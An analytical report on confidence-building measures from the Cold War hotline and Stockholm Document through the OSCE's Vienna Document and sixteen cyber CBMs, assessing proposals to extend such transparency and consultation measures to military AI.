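# Cyber confidence-building measures at the OSCE, the UN and the OECD, and whether they can be extended to military AI

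## What confidence-building measures are and who makes them

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are voluntary steps that states agree on to reduce misunderstanding, tension and the risk of unintended conflict. A state might tell its neighbours about a large military exercise weeks ahead, publish its defence budget, or name an office that answers urgent messages from other governments. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes CBMs as "planned procedures" meant to prevent fighting or keep it from escalating, ease military tension and build trust between countries. The term entered diplomacy in Cold War Europe, where states worried about troops and tanks. States have since applied the idea to biological research, outer space and cyberspace, and some now want to apply it to military uses of AI.

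A government can see much of what another state's forces do but little of why they do it. A fleet leaving port for an exercise or an evacuation can at first look the same as one leaving to attack. If the watching government wrongly assumes an attack and puts its own forces on alert, the other side may misread that alert in turn. *Hot Line Agreements*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the United States used its direct line to Moscow during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent a misreading of its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The messages changed what Soviet leaders had reason to believe about those movements without changing either navy's strength.

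### From the hotline to Stockholm

That line was a product of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, and a conference of experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss them, without conclusive results. In December 1962, two months after the crisis, the United States proposed a link between capitals for crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy. The two governments signed an agreement to build one on 20 June 1963. It had a wire telegraph circuit and a radio telegraph circuit as a backup. Each side undertook to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Kennedy (1963) presented the link as a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation" and hoped that broader agreements would follow.

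The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement governed how US and Soviet crews handled their ships and aircraft. In the late 1960s the two countries' ships had bumped one another, and ships and aircraft on both sides had made threatening movements. Under the agreement, whose terms FAS sets out, each navy promised not to simulate attacks on the other's ships, to keep its surveillance vessels at a safe distance and, as a rule, to give three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping or aircraft. The two sides agreed to review the agreement every year, and they were still meeting to do so in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though this was an official's impression rather than a count. US–Soviet relations had been poor for several years by then,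 so general goodwill is an unlikely explanation for any decline.

CBMs became a multilateral tool with *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which 35 states concluded at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They feared that one bloc might use a big exercise as cover for a surprise attack, so they agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and on Soviet territory the rule covered only the area within 250 kilometres of the European border. In an OSCE article, Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel who once advised the German delegation, counts 72 large manoeuvres that states gave notice of between 1975 and 1986. Observers attended only 47 of them, under tight restrictions.

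The 1986 Stockholm Document was much stricter. For the first year and a half of the talks, the Soviet side wanted declarations of principle while NATO wanted concrete procedures, according to the commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986). A substantive result looked possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections on its soil. The document required states to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to those with at least 17,000 troops. States could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops without announcing it in the previous year's calendar. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse, though it did not have to accept more than three a year.

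Even in these inspections, the host could keep inspectors out of sensitive points, defence installations, vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors could look over an area from the ground or the air and confirm, for example, that a field held 300 tanks, but they could not look inside the tanks.

The OSCE calls its military measures confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). States later incorporated the Stockholm rules into the Vienna Document, which they first agreed in 1990.

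### How to sort the measures

In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas sorts CBMs by what states do under them. Under transparency measures, states share information, such as notice of an exercise or a paper on defence policy. Under cooperation measures, they set up contact or joint work, for instance by naming a point of contact (an official or office that receives urgent messages from other states). Constraint measures limit what states do. Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if its wording explicitly calls for restraint, because almost any promise to announce troop movements implies a promise not to move troops unannounced.

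Constraint measures are rare, and Puscas finds them mostly in bilateral and regional agreements. Her table of examples covers biological weapons, cyberspace, outer space and European military affairs, but lists only the Vienna Document under constraint. In 2013 a UN expert group also recommended that states avoid destroying spacecraft in ways that leave long-lived debris, which looks like constraint by Puscas's own test. Even counting that recommendation, states agree far more readily to talk than to limit their actions.

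The other classification comes from the same group's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (United Nations, 2013). Its fifteen government experts, including one each from the United States, China and Russia, agreed by consensus, in a single sentence, that some CBMs deal with capabilities and others with behaviours. Capability measures concern what a state possesses, and behaviour measures concern how it acts. Measures in the same category under one classification can fall into different categories under the other, as shown by examples from the Cold War agreements and from the much longer list in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures*.

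| | Capabilities | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Reports of arms imports and exports to the UN Register of Conventional Arms | 42 days' notice of a large exercise (Stockholm) |
| **Cooperation** | Joint military research centres | The Moscow–Washington hotline |
| **Constraint** | Limits on the number or type of weapons in use | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships (Incidents at Sea) |

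A state can do most of what stands in the behaviour column without giving away anything about its equipment. The capability column costs more.

### What "voluntary" means, and how CBMs differ from arms control

"Voluntary" covers several degrees of obligation. In the loosest sense, a state decides each time whether to act at all. For example, the CSCE said that states may notify major troop movements, as distinct from manoeuvres, "at their own discretion". Similarly, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) relays the General Assembly's invitation to submit information about CBMs for conventional arms "on a voluntary basis", so a government that submits nothing breaks no commitment.

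Governments that adopt a politically binding measure commit to carrying it out whenever its conditions arise, but the commitment is not enforceable as law. The mandate for the Stockholm talks, quoted in the annex to CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1987), called for measures "of military significance and politically binding". The resulting document is not a treaty, but it requires governments to accept inspectors.

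Puscas reports the view of UNIDIR specialists that even a voluntary measure creates an expectation of compliance, since states that suddenly abandoned a long-standing practice have met stern political reactions. Compliance with routine reporting has been weaker. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to exchange yearly forms on laboratories, outbreaks and defence research, but submissions have been scant and inconsistent. The specialists attribute this more to unwillingness than to lack of staff. The two findings are compatible, because a state attracts more attention by abandoning a practice than by never adopting it.

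Arms control treaties usually cap or ban weapons, while CBMs mostly leave them unrestricted. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, did not directly affect the size, weaponry or force structure of either side, according to FAS. Treaties are also legally binding and often provide for verification, meaning checks by inspection or other evidence that a state has done what it said. The 2013 experts insisted that voluntary measures should complement verification in arms control agreements, not replace it. But they also wanted other parties to be able to confirm that a state had carried out a CBM, which is hard to do for anything that happens inside a computer.

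The distinction between CBMs and arms control is not always clear. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a CBM in the form of a legal agreement. The catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of State's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972) lists its number in the US treaty series and shows that it entered into force on the day it was signed. The Stockholm measures included verification but did not have that legal form. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* defines arms control broadly, as all military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, which would include CBMs. The cyber measures are easier to classify because they are voluntary and involve no inspections.

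### The OSCE, the UN and the OECD

The OSCE has 57 participating states across Europe, Central Asia and North America, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. It exists to prevent conflict among them, and its remit covers military security as well as elections and human rights. It adopted sixteen cyber CBMs in two sets, in 2013 and 2016.

The United Nations includes nearly every state in the world, and its first purpose is to maintain international peace and security. It has collected reports on military spending since 1981 and on arms transfers since 1991. In August, a board that advises the UN on disarmament called transparency and confidence-building measures "indispensable pillars" of peace and security, in a report that also covered AI and cyberspace (United Nations, 2026). UN expert and working groups have also drawn up cyber measures. Both organisations use the term "information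 and communications technologies" (ICT) where others say "cyber".

The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are mostly wealthy market economies that use it to compare policies and agree economic standards. Military security is outside its remit. It runs voluntary reporting on digital security and AI, but it is not known to have adopted any cyber CBMs. *Overview Of Existing Confidence Building Measures As Applied To Cyberspace* (Ciglic and Ott, 2020) surveys work on such measures at the UN, the OSCE, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Organization of American States. A mention of "OECD cyber confidence-building measures" is thus almost certainly a mistaken reference to the OSCE. The OECD may also be a poor fit for such measures, because states have mostly agreed CBMs with adversaries, and neither Russia nor China is an OECD member.

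### Military AI and technical detail

Military AI here means AI that armed forces use for any purpose. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), the framing paper for UNIDIR's project, lists logistics, readiness assessments, mission planning, battlefield data processing, target identification and navigation. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, are only one kind of military AI. The effects of a failure depend on the use. Software that sends supplies down the wrong road need not alarm other states, but a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis might. States have not agreed on a definition of AI, and some delegates at a 2024 UNIDIR workshop saw this as an obstacle. Others pointed out that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon.

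Technical detail means information on how a system is built, tested or performs, as distinct from policies, organisation and contacts. In one of Puscas's hypothetical failures, the image-recognition model in a combat drone mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles. How often the model makes that mistake, what images its developers trained it on and in what weather they tested it are all technical detail. A published rule that an officer must confirm every target is policy, and the name of the office to call after an accident is a contact. A foreign government could not learn from either whether the model can recognise a bus. The Stockholm notifications similarly gave the number of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters in an exercise, but not how well the equipment worked.

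## The Vienna Document and proposals to apply it to military AI

The Vienna Document, the OSCE's main set of CSBMs, requires states to exchange more data about their weapons than most CBMs do. States revised the original 1990 text in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The current text, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), is politically binding on all 57 participating States. It deals mainly with ground forces. Its zone of application covers Europe and Central Asia, which excludes tanks that the United States keeps in Texas or that Russia keeps east of the Urals.

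### What states must disclose

By 15 December each year, every state sends the others data on its forces, valid from 1 January. The data show the chain of command down to brigades and regiments. For each combat unit, they give the peacetime location, the authorised number of personnel and the number of major weapons of each type, including battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters. States also announce which major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year, how many, and whether these will replace older ones or add to them. A state that changes the structure of its forces for more than 21 days must also report this, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

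States supply technical data on each type of weapon separately. For an artillery piece this means little more than the name and calibre. For a helicopter it includes the main role and built-in weapons. These data help foreign officers recognise and classify the equipment but reveal little about how well it works. A state that deploys a new type of major weapon must also arrange a demonstration for representatives of all the other states. Since 2011 states have been able to hold the demonstration before formal deployment and combine it with another event to save money.

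As under the Stockholm rules, a state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise or other large military activity that reaches any size threshold in the middle column below, and must invite foreign observers to one that reaches any threshold in the right column.

| | Advance notice | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
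| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers (100 mm and above) | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in an amphibious, helicopter or parachute landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The document also limits each state to one activity with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks within three calendar years. Puscas's table includes the document because of this constraint.

Other states can check much of this on the ground. In an inspection, a foreign team tours an area to see what military activity is under way. The Stockholm limit of three inspections a year still applies. In an evaluation visit, a team checks a particular unit against the data its government has declared, and the unit's commander briefs the team on personnel and equipment. A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every sixty units it has reported, up to fifteen visits. A government worried by unusual military activity can also ask the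 state responsible for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If it is not satisfied with the answer, it can call a meeting, and either side can bring in all the participating States.

### One tank, before and after a software update

Suppose an army buys a new type of battle tank with a 120-millimetre gun and assigns it to one of its brigades. The other states would learn the following:

- how many of the tanks the army plans to deploy, and whether they add to or replace older ones;
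- how many each unit holds, where the unit is based in peacetime and how many personnel it is authorised to have;
- the tank's type, national name, main gun calibre and unladen weight;
- because the type is new, its track width, and whether it has night vision, additional armour, the ability to float and snorkelling equipment for deep water.

Their representatives would also see the tank at a demonstration.

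A year later the army installs software that searches the tank's camera images for vehicles, ranks them as targets and shows the ranking to the crew. None of the items on the list changes, including the gun's calibre, the width of the tracks and the number of tanks in the brigade. Officers on an evaluation visit would find exactly what the army had declared. If the army treated the updated tank as a new version, it would fill in the same fields, none of which covers the software. Visitors might notice an extra camera on the turret, but they could not tell from it what happens to the images.

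The updated tank could still behave quite differently. Its crew might fire sooner, or fire at the wrong vehicle because the software ranked it first. A neighbour that relied on the declared data would have no reason to expect either change.

The same gap exists for drones. *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence* (Nadibaidze, 2022) describes a 2021 report to the UN Security Council that mentioned Turkish-made Kargu 2 drones in the Libyan civil war in connection with weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The report prompted headlines about the age of killer robots, but it is hard to establish whether anyone used a given weapon in autonomous mode, in Libya or elsewhere, and counting the drones would not settle it.

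### Miotto's proposal, chapter by chapter

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) is the fullest attempt to make the existing rules work for AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, accepts that states will not let foreigners inspect their military software. A state that published the limits and biases of its models would show adversaries where its forces are weak, and researchers are also unsure how to test whether such systems behave as intended. He therefore sets aside measures such as system cards, in which developers describe what a model can and cannot do. He asks instead what states could disclose about the hardware that carries the AI, and about their plans for it.

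His argument rests on the claim that if a state sends a drone with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border, its neighbours may care more about why it is there, and whether it signals a change of military posture, than about whether the navigation works. This is plausible in ordinary circumstances, but less so in another of his examples, in which the navigation fails and the drone strays into a rival's airspace. The rival then badly needs to know whether the software really failed.

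Miotto proposes that states voluntarily apply three chapters of the Vienna Document to AI, because he does not expect states to amend the text soon.

Under Chapter II, on defence planning, states already exchange their intentions for the size, training and equipment of their forces, along with their doctrine and budgets. They also estimate research and development spending for the later years of a five-year plan, where they have such estimates. Miotto proposes that they add AI budgets, AI research, weapons with built-in AI and any new doctrine for using them. States would discuss this information at the High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar, a meeting of defence chiefs, diplomats and academics usually held every five years. For the tank, this could mean a line in a procurement plan stating that the army is buying targeting software for its armoured brigades. That would be the first official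 sign that the software exists, but would not show what it does.

Chapter III covers risk reduction, including "hazardous incidents of a military nature". A state whose forces are involved in such an incident should inform the others through a point of contact, and a state affected by it can ask for clarification. Miotto proposes using this channel when an AI system malfunctions. States would also use the OSCE's secure communications network to share the location of each incident, the type of weapon and what went wrong, such as an airspace violation or a misidentified target. This part of the proposal needs the least new agreement, because the duty to inform applies whatever equipment caused the incident.

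A hotline can deliver an explanation quickly, but the other side may not believe it. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) describes an incident in September 2022 in which a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at an unarmed British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction, but intercepts available to the British suggested that the pilot had fired deliberately after an ambiguous command from the ground. If a state blamed an error in a targeting model, there might be no conversation to intercept, and only the state that owned the model would have the logs. The other side would therefore need some technical detail to judge the explanation.

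Chapter IV covers contacts, including demonstrations of new weapons. Miotto suggests that a state could show, for instance, how a new armoured vehicle plans its route and changes it on the way, and explain what older models could not do. It would not have to reveal the algorithm or the training data. He thinks some states would welcome the chance to impress adversaries as well as friends. He is probably right, but the host chooses the vehicle, the route and the weather, so guests learn only what the system does when it works. The existing duty also covers only new types of major weapon, so if an army updates the software in a tank it demonstrated years ago, a second demonstration would be voluntary.

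He leaves out the observation of exercises under Chapter VI, which he expects states to find too intrusive. He also considers only weapons that the document already covers, which excludes warships and nuclear command systems.

### What Egel and Nadibaidze would add

Two earlier proposals, both from an essay competition that the OSCE ran with a Hamburg peace research institute, cover weapons rather than military AI as a whole. Egel (2021), in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, proposes measures for partially autonomous weapons. By this she means weapons that perform some functions on their own but still let a human intervene, such as air defence systems and many armed drones. This category is much broader than strictly autonomous weapons and would probably include the tank with target-ranking software.

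Egel would have states disclose more than Miotto would. Each state would list the types of autonomous weapons it possesses in a register. The Vienna Document already obliges states to report new types of major weapon, but, as she points out, it does not separate autonomous weapons from manually operated ones. States would also report whether each system's autonomy covers navigation, the selection of targets or the decision to engage, and whether a human must approve each attack or can only override the machine. They would share their doctrine for using these weapons, for example a rule that software may select buildings as targets but never individual people. They would also admit visitors to training and show them how operators keep control.

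Under these rules, the updated tank would finally have an entry. It might state that software proposes targets, the crew decides and a human must approve every shot. It would still omit how often the software is wrong and how long a crew has to check a suggestion in combat. The value of human approval largely depends on that time. A visitor to a calm training session could see that the crew is able to reject a target, but not how often it does.

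Another problem with the register is that each state would decide which of its own weapons belong in it. Nadibaidze compares the official positions of France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which all favour human control over weapons but define autonomous weapons differently. France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons and rejects only the former. Russia wants a definition that leaves room for legitimate defence interests. The United Kingdom has described an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction", which hardly any existing weapon does. A government that applied such a definition could honestly declare no weapons at all. Egel's choice of partial autonomy is meant to avoid this, but it would work only if states agreed on which functions count.

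Nadibaidze proposes fewer disclosures and a stronger commitment. States would first exchange information and observations on their use of weaponised AI within the CSBM framework, though she does not specify what the information should contain. They would then adopt a political declaration, or a manual of good practice, that commits them to human control over the use of force and defines what that means. Because the commitment would apply to all conventional weapons, states would not first need to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, a question that has held up the UN talks. The declaration would not include information about any particular tank, but other states could cite it if a state let a tank's software fire without a crew's decision. Nadibaidze concedes, however, that nobody can currently verify how much control humans have over such weapons.

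The three proposals compare as follows.

| | What states would disclose | What others would learn about the tank's software |
|---|---|---|
| Egel | Types of partially autonomous weapon, their autonomous functions, the human role, doctrine; visits to training | That it ranks targets and that the crew must approve each shot |
| Nadibaidze | Unspecified information on use, then a shared commitment to human control | Nothing specific, but a standard for its use |
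| Miotto | Plans, budgets and doctrine; incidents; demonstrations of hardware | That the army is buying it, and perhaps how it performs in a demonstration |

None of these proposals would have a state report test results or error rates. Egel's comes closest to technical detail because it covers the division of work between crew and software, which is part of how the system is built. It would also require the most of states that distrust one another.

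### Twenty years of stalled updates

All three authors mention the possibility of changing the Vienna Document itself. Egel suggests an addendum on autonomous weapons, which she thinks states would find acceptable because it follows the document's own precedents. The record gives little support for her view. The 2011 version ended an eleven-year deadlock with modest changes: standard co-ordinates for unit locations, updated rules for visits to helicopter bases, and respect for the host's public holidays when planning inspections.

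States promised to reissue the document at least every five years. At that point, about eighteen further proposals were before the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body that deals with military matters, according to the OSCE's article *Vienna Document 2011*. Several would have lowered the thresholds for announcing exercises, which dated from 1992, when European armies were much larger. In June 2012, a resolution before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly called for the same change (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, 2012). States agreed that year only to encourage voluntary notice of their most significant exercises below the thresholds. The 9,000-troop threshold still stands, and states never produced the reissues due by 2016 and 2021. Graef counts more than 100 proposed amendments since 2011, of which states adopted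 four minor ones.

Efforts to modernise the Vienna Document have stalled partly because, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia and the NATO countries wanted changes at different times. Before 2014 Russia made several proposals, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007. Later in the decade NATO members became more open to change, but Russia withdrew its proposals and demanded that NATO first give up its policy of containment. These disputes were mostly about the number of soldiers and tanks in an exercise, which is far easier to define and check than autonomy.

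The old thresholds are also poorly suited to new weapons. An exercise with 2,000 soldiers and several hundred armed drones would fall below every threshold in the table above, so no state would have to announce it. Both sides in Ukraine have relied heavily on drones with increasingly autonomous functions, according to Graef, although they have also used enough tanks and artillery to keep the older categories relevant.

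### From the data exchange to the war

The Vienna Document kept working under strain for a while. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, by October 2014, the first year of the conflict in Ukraine, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits there, and 11 states in five visits to Russia. Visitors could not enter areas outside the Ukrainian government's control. In April and December 2021, several states used the consultation procedure to ask about the Russian build-up near Ukraine's borders. Russia invaded two months after the second request. CBMs can reduce the risk of a war that nobody wants, but they do little beyond giving others some warning when a government has decided to attack.

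The document's main duties then lapsed one after another. Many states had stopped hosting inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In January 2022 Russia stopped carrying out the inspection rules, citing COVID-19. Nobody has used the consultation procedure since March 2022. The yearly data exchange was still running in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war, when the Arms Control Association last updated its account. Russia halted its information sharing that year, and Ukraine has since done the same, according to Graef. NATO and EU members have ruled out inspections in Russia and Belarus under a policy of "no business as usual". Zagorski, writing from a research institute in Moscow, calls the document "not operational amid the war in Ukraine" in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE* (2024).

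The Vienna Document formally remains in force. In June 2026 the OSCE still described it as binding all 57 states and as a valuable means of preventing further escalation. Some of its parts survive among states that trust one another, and those states could add AI to their exchanges now. Miotto's voluntary route is realistic for them, and he acknowledges that existing talks on the subject mainly involve like-minded countries. But countries such as Finland and Germany are unlikely to misread each other's military movements. The measures would matter most between NATO members and Russia, where the channels he wants to use have mostly closed. The doctrine seminar last met in February 2021 and needs the consent of every state to meet again. Graef gives early 2026 as the formal date for the next one.

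Even discussing military AI at the OSCE has proved difficult. In late January 2025 Spain, which was about to take the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation, announced a discussion on the responsible military use of emerging technologies. Several states welcomed it. Russia objected that the Forum was the wrong place and pointed to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which covers only a small part of military AI. In case states would not amend the Vienna Document, Egel proposed a separate set of voluntary measures modelled on the OSCE's cyber CBMs. States agreed on the second set of cyber CBMs in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, when updates to the Vienna Document had already stalled. A separate text is therefore more promising, though it too would need Russia's consent.

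## The OSCE's sixteen cyber measures

The cyber measures needed Russia's consent as well, and the first attempt to win it failed. In April 2012, the OSCE's *Decision No. 1039* (2012) set up an informal working group, open to all participating states, to draft CBMs for ICT. A US ambassador chaired it. Foreign ministers were due to consider a first set of measures in Dublin that December. Nextgov's *Cyber early warning deal collapses after Russia balks* (2012) cites a US official who said that 54 of 56 delegations had agreed and that Russia "killed" the deal. The official guessed that the Arab Spring had left Moscow more worried about its regime than about its networks. Russian diplomats did not respond to the outlet, so this is one side's account. Cogan (2014), one of the ambassadors who led the Irish team, reports considerable progress without consensus in *Ireland's 2012 Chairmanship of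 the OSCE* and blames nobody.

The 2012 drafts came closer to military matters than the final texts did. Carr's blog post *OSCE's Cyber Security Confidence Building Measures Revealed by Anonymous* (2012) reproduced a restricted draft that hackers had taken from an OSCE web server. It invited states to give their views on topics including "doctrine" and "concepts of operating in cyberspace". A draft that Nextgov saw in December provided for exchanges of views on the use of information technology in conflict. Lithuania proposed a constraint measure, under which states would promise to "refrain from directing malicious cyber activities against critical infrastructure" on which civilians depend. Azerbaijan supported the proposal and complained that the draft contained only voluntary actions, most of which states already carried out through other organisations. None of this wording reached the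 final texts, and it is not clear from the leaked papers who had it removed.

States reached consensus a year later. On 3 December 2013 the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular decision-making body, adopted eleven measures at a ten-minute special meeting in Kyiv. The OSCE's *Decision No. 1106* (2013) sets them out. Russia attached a statement that it would be guided by non-interference in internal affairs and by each state's right to govern the internet in its "national information space".

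The OSCE adopted five more measures on 10 March 2016 in *Decision No. 1202* (2016). The agenda of the same meeting included an item on Russian aggression against Ukraine. Russia nevertheless praised the result as proof that states could agree on such questions "regardless of the political situation". Russia and the United States could both accept the measures without giving up their views of the internet. In its *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016), the Russian Foreign Ministry valued that the measures were voluntary, that governments had the key role in protecting infrastructure, and that sensitive information would travel through protected channels. The United States, in its own statement, stressed human rights online and a role for companies and civil society in running the internet.

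### What states agreed to do

The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes the measures as non-binding but says all 57 states have made a political commitment to adhere to them. States can still decline most of what the measures propose, because nearly every measure contains the words "voluntarily" or "on a voluntary basis". The firmest wording is in three of the 2013 measures, under which states "will" use the OSCE as a platform for dialogue (measure 5), "will nominate a contact point" (measure 8) and "will" send experts to at least three meetings a year (measure 11). A general clause keeps participation voluntary even under these three measures.

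Several measures involve sharing information. Under measure 1, states give their "national views on various aspects of national and transnational threats". Under measure 4, they describe what they have done to keep the internet open, secure and reliable, and under measure 7 they share their "national organization; strategies; policies and programmes". For measures 1 and 7, each state decides how much information to provide, so a government could comply by writing one page about criminal gangs. States planned to exchange information by 31 October 2014 and every year after that, each in a single combined submission. Other states can ask about a submission in the working group or directly, but they have no right to check it.

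Two further measures concern cooperation between national authorities. Measure 2 covers cooperation and information exchange in general, and Measure 6 encourages states to have modern laws that let their police and other authorities quickly exchange information about criminal and terrorist uses of ICT.

The measures on consultation are the closest to the Cold War aim of preventing states from misreading each other. Suppose a power company finds malicious software in its control room, taking orders from a server in a neighbouring country. Its government may suspect the neighbour's intelligence service, although criminals could have rented the server. Under measure 3, the two governments can consult privately before either makes a public accusation. The Vienna Document gives a state 48 hours to explain unusual military activity, but measure 3 sets no deadline and does not specify the level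 of the talks. Measure 10 lets states use OSCE channels for such exchanges, including the secure network that links their capitals. Under measure 13, states train officials to use protected channels and clarify how to handle requests from abroad. Measure 12 adds workshops, seminars and round tables.

Measure 8, on contact points, is the most precise. States name a contact and voluntarily supply the details of the national teams that respond to computer incidents. They update these details every year and report any change within thirty days. They also arrange for senior officials to reach one another quickly.

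Measure 9 deals with terminology. Each state picks the terms it considers relevant and supplies its own definitions. In the longer term, states would "endeavour to produce a consensus glossary".

Measure 15, the longest, covers cooperation between the authorities that protect critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its suggestions for joint work include preparing crisis procedures for disruptions that cross borders, classifying incidents by "scale and seriousness", and sharing which systems each state considers critical. States could also raise awareness of the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines.

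Much of this infrastructure belongs to private companies, so under measure 14 states promote partnerships between government and business. Under measure 16, states "encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit, and share information on "available remedies". If a company learns of a flaw in a widely used router, for example, the state would encourage it to tell the manufacturer and would pass on details of the fix. The measure does not commit a government to report a flaw that its own intelligence service has found and wants to exploit.

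The OSCE classifies its eleven 2013 measures as transparency measures and its five 2016 measures as cooperative ones. The 2013 measures on contact points and consultations would also count as cooperative under Puscas's classification. None of the sixteen is a constraint measure, because none calls on a state to refrain from anything.

### Where the military appears

The OSCE's *Cyber/ICT Security*, an overview of this work, begins with the fact that many states are investing in offensive and defensive capabilities, some of them for disrupting critical networks. Yet the word "military" occurs only once in the sixteen measures, and "capabilities" does not occur at all. These are the passages that touch on military matters, conflict or national security:

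| Passage | Words | What states undertake |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "misperception, escalation, and conflict" | Nothing specific; these are the risks that the measures should reduce |
| Measure 3 | "political or military tension or conflict" | To hold voluntary consultations |
| Measure 8 | "at the national security level" | To set up rapid communication so that officials can raise concerns |
| Measure 12 | "reduce the risk of conflict" and "peaceful use of ICTs" | To share information and hold workshops and similar events |
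| Measure 13 | "misperception, escalation, and conflict" | To hold activities for officials on protected channels and on handling requests |

In each passage, conflict is a danger that states should discuss and try to avoid. No measure commits a state to disclose its military cyber units, its doctrine for using them or the tools they have. A government may volunteer such information, since measure 7 covers "national organization", which is broad enough to include a military cyber command. Pleil (2025) notes in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* that several states have referred to offensive cyber capabilities in their national strategies, so sharing a strategy may confirm that a state has them.

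But a state could create a unit to break into foreign power grids and carry out all sixteen measures without mentioning it. The Vienna Document obliges states to report the number and location of their tank units, but the cyber measures do not oblige them to report even that much about their cyber units.

### What states have carried out

Pleil, a researcher at the Berlin think tank interface, studied six organisations that have adopted cyber CBMs. She analysed documents and interviewed diplomats, researchers and practitioners to identify observable actions by states. She then rated each measure as widely implemented, implemented but not widely, not implemented, or impossible to judge for lack of data. Her working group included German diplomats and officials of some of the organisations she studied. They know the practice best but have reason to view it favourably.

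Her ratings for the OSCE are as follows.

| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Widely implemented | 3 (consultations), 5 (OSCE as a platform), 6 (laws on criminal use), 7 (organisation and strategies), 8 (contact points), 9 (terminology, national lists only), 10 (OSCE channels), 11 (expert meetings), 13 (protected channels), 14 (private sector), 15 (critical infrastructure) |
| Implemented, but not widely | 1 (views on threats), 4 (open and secure internet), 12 (workshops), 16 (vulnerabilities) |
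| Too little data | 2 (cooperation between national authorities) |

Eleven measures out of sixteen is a high score for a voluntary scheme, but the evidence behind it varies a great deal.

Implementation is strongest for the contact points. About 60 per cent of states had named one in 2015, and all but one have now. The OSCE's secretariat tests the list twice a year. In the simplest test, contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details, and in harder ones they have 48 hours to respond to an invented incident that affects several countries. The secretariat gives states anonymised results, and Pleil reports a good response rate overall. She also cites a figure of 98 per cent for states that have implemented at least one measure, or 56 of the 57. Most of them probably qualify through the contact point alone.

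Work on terminology also produced a public online glossary. A team of students in Serbia extracted more than 1,800 terms and their definitions from 225 documents that states had shared, and the glossary now has over 2,000 terms. It shows how each state uses a term, but states have given up on their longer-term aim of agreeing on common definitions. Pleil attributes this to the political differences built into the terms. Even the OSCE's usual phrase, "cyber/ICT security", was a compromise between delegations.

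States have practised the consultation procedure but never used it in a real case. They have nine standard message templates, for instance for reporting an incident, asking for information or expressing concern, and they rehearsed the procedure in simulated crises in 2024 and 2025. Pleil rates measure 3 as widely implemented based on these exercises. That is a fair description of states' preparation, but it remains unclear whether a government that suspected a serious attack by a rival would use the procedure or believe the reply.

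States carried out several other measures for reasons unrelated to the OSCE. Pleil calls this implicit implementation, as opposed to explicit steps such as naming a contact point. Her main evidence for measure 6 is that 85 per cent of OSCE states, not including Russia, have signed or ratified the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that entered into force in 2004, nine years before the measure existed. Under measure 15, 35 of the 57 states have a scale for classifying cyber incidents or are developing one, largely because EU law led member states to do so. Counting 35 states, some with unfinished scales, as wide implementation is generous. Azerbaijan complained in 2012 that states already did most of these things elsewhere, and it was at least partly right.

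The weaker results mostly concern information that states might prefer to keep private. Only some states regularly use the OSCE's secure channel to share views on threats under measure 1. Few have a national policy on reporting vulnerabilities. The OSCE's internal platform held more than 200 documents on national strategies and organisation by 2019. States have used the platform less in recent years, although they also publish such documents on their own websites.

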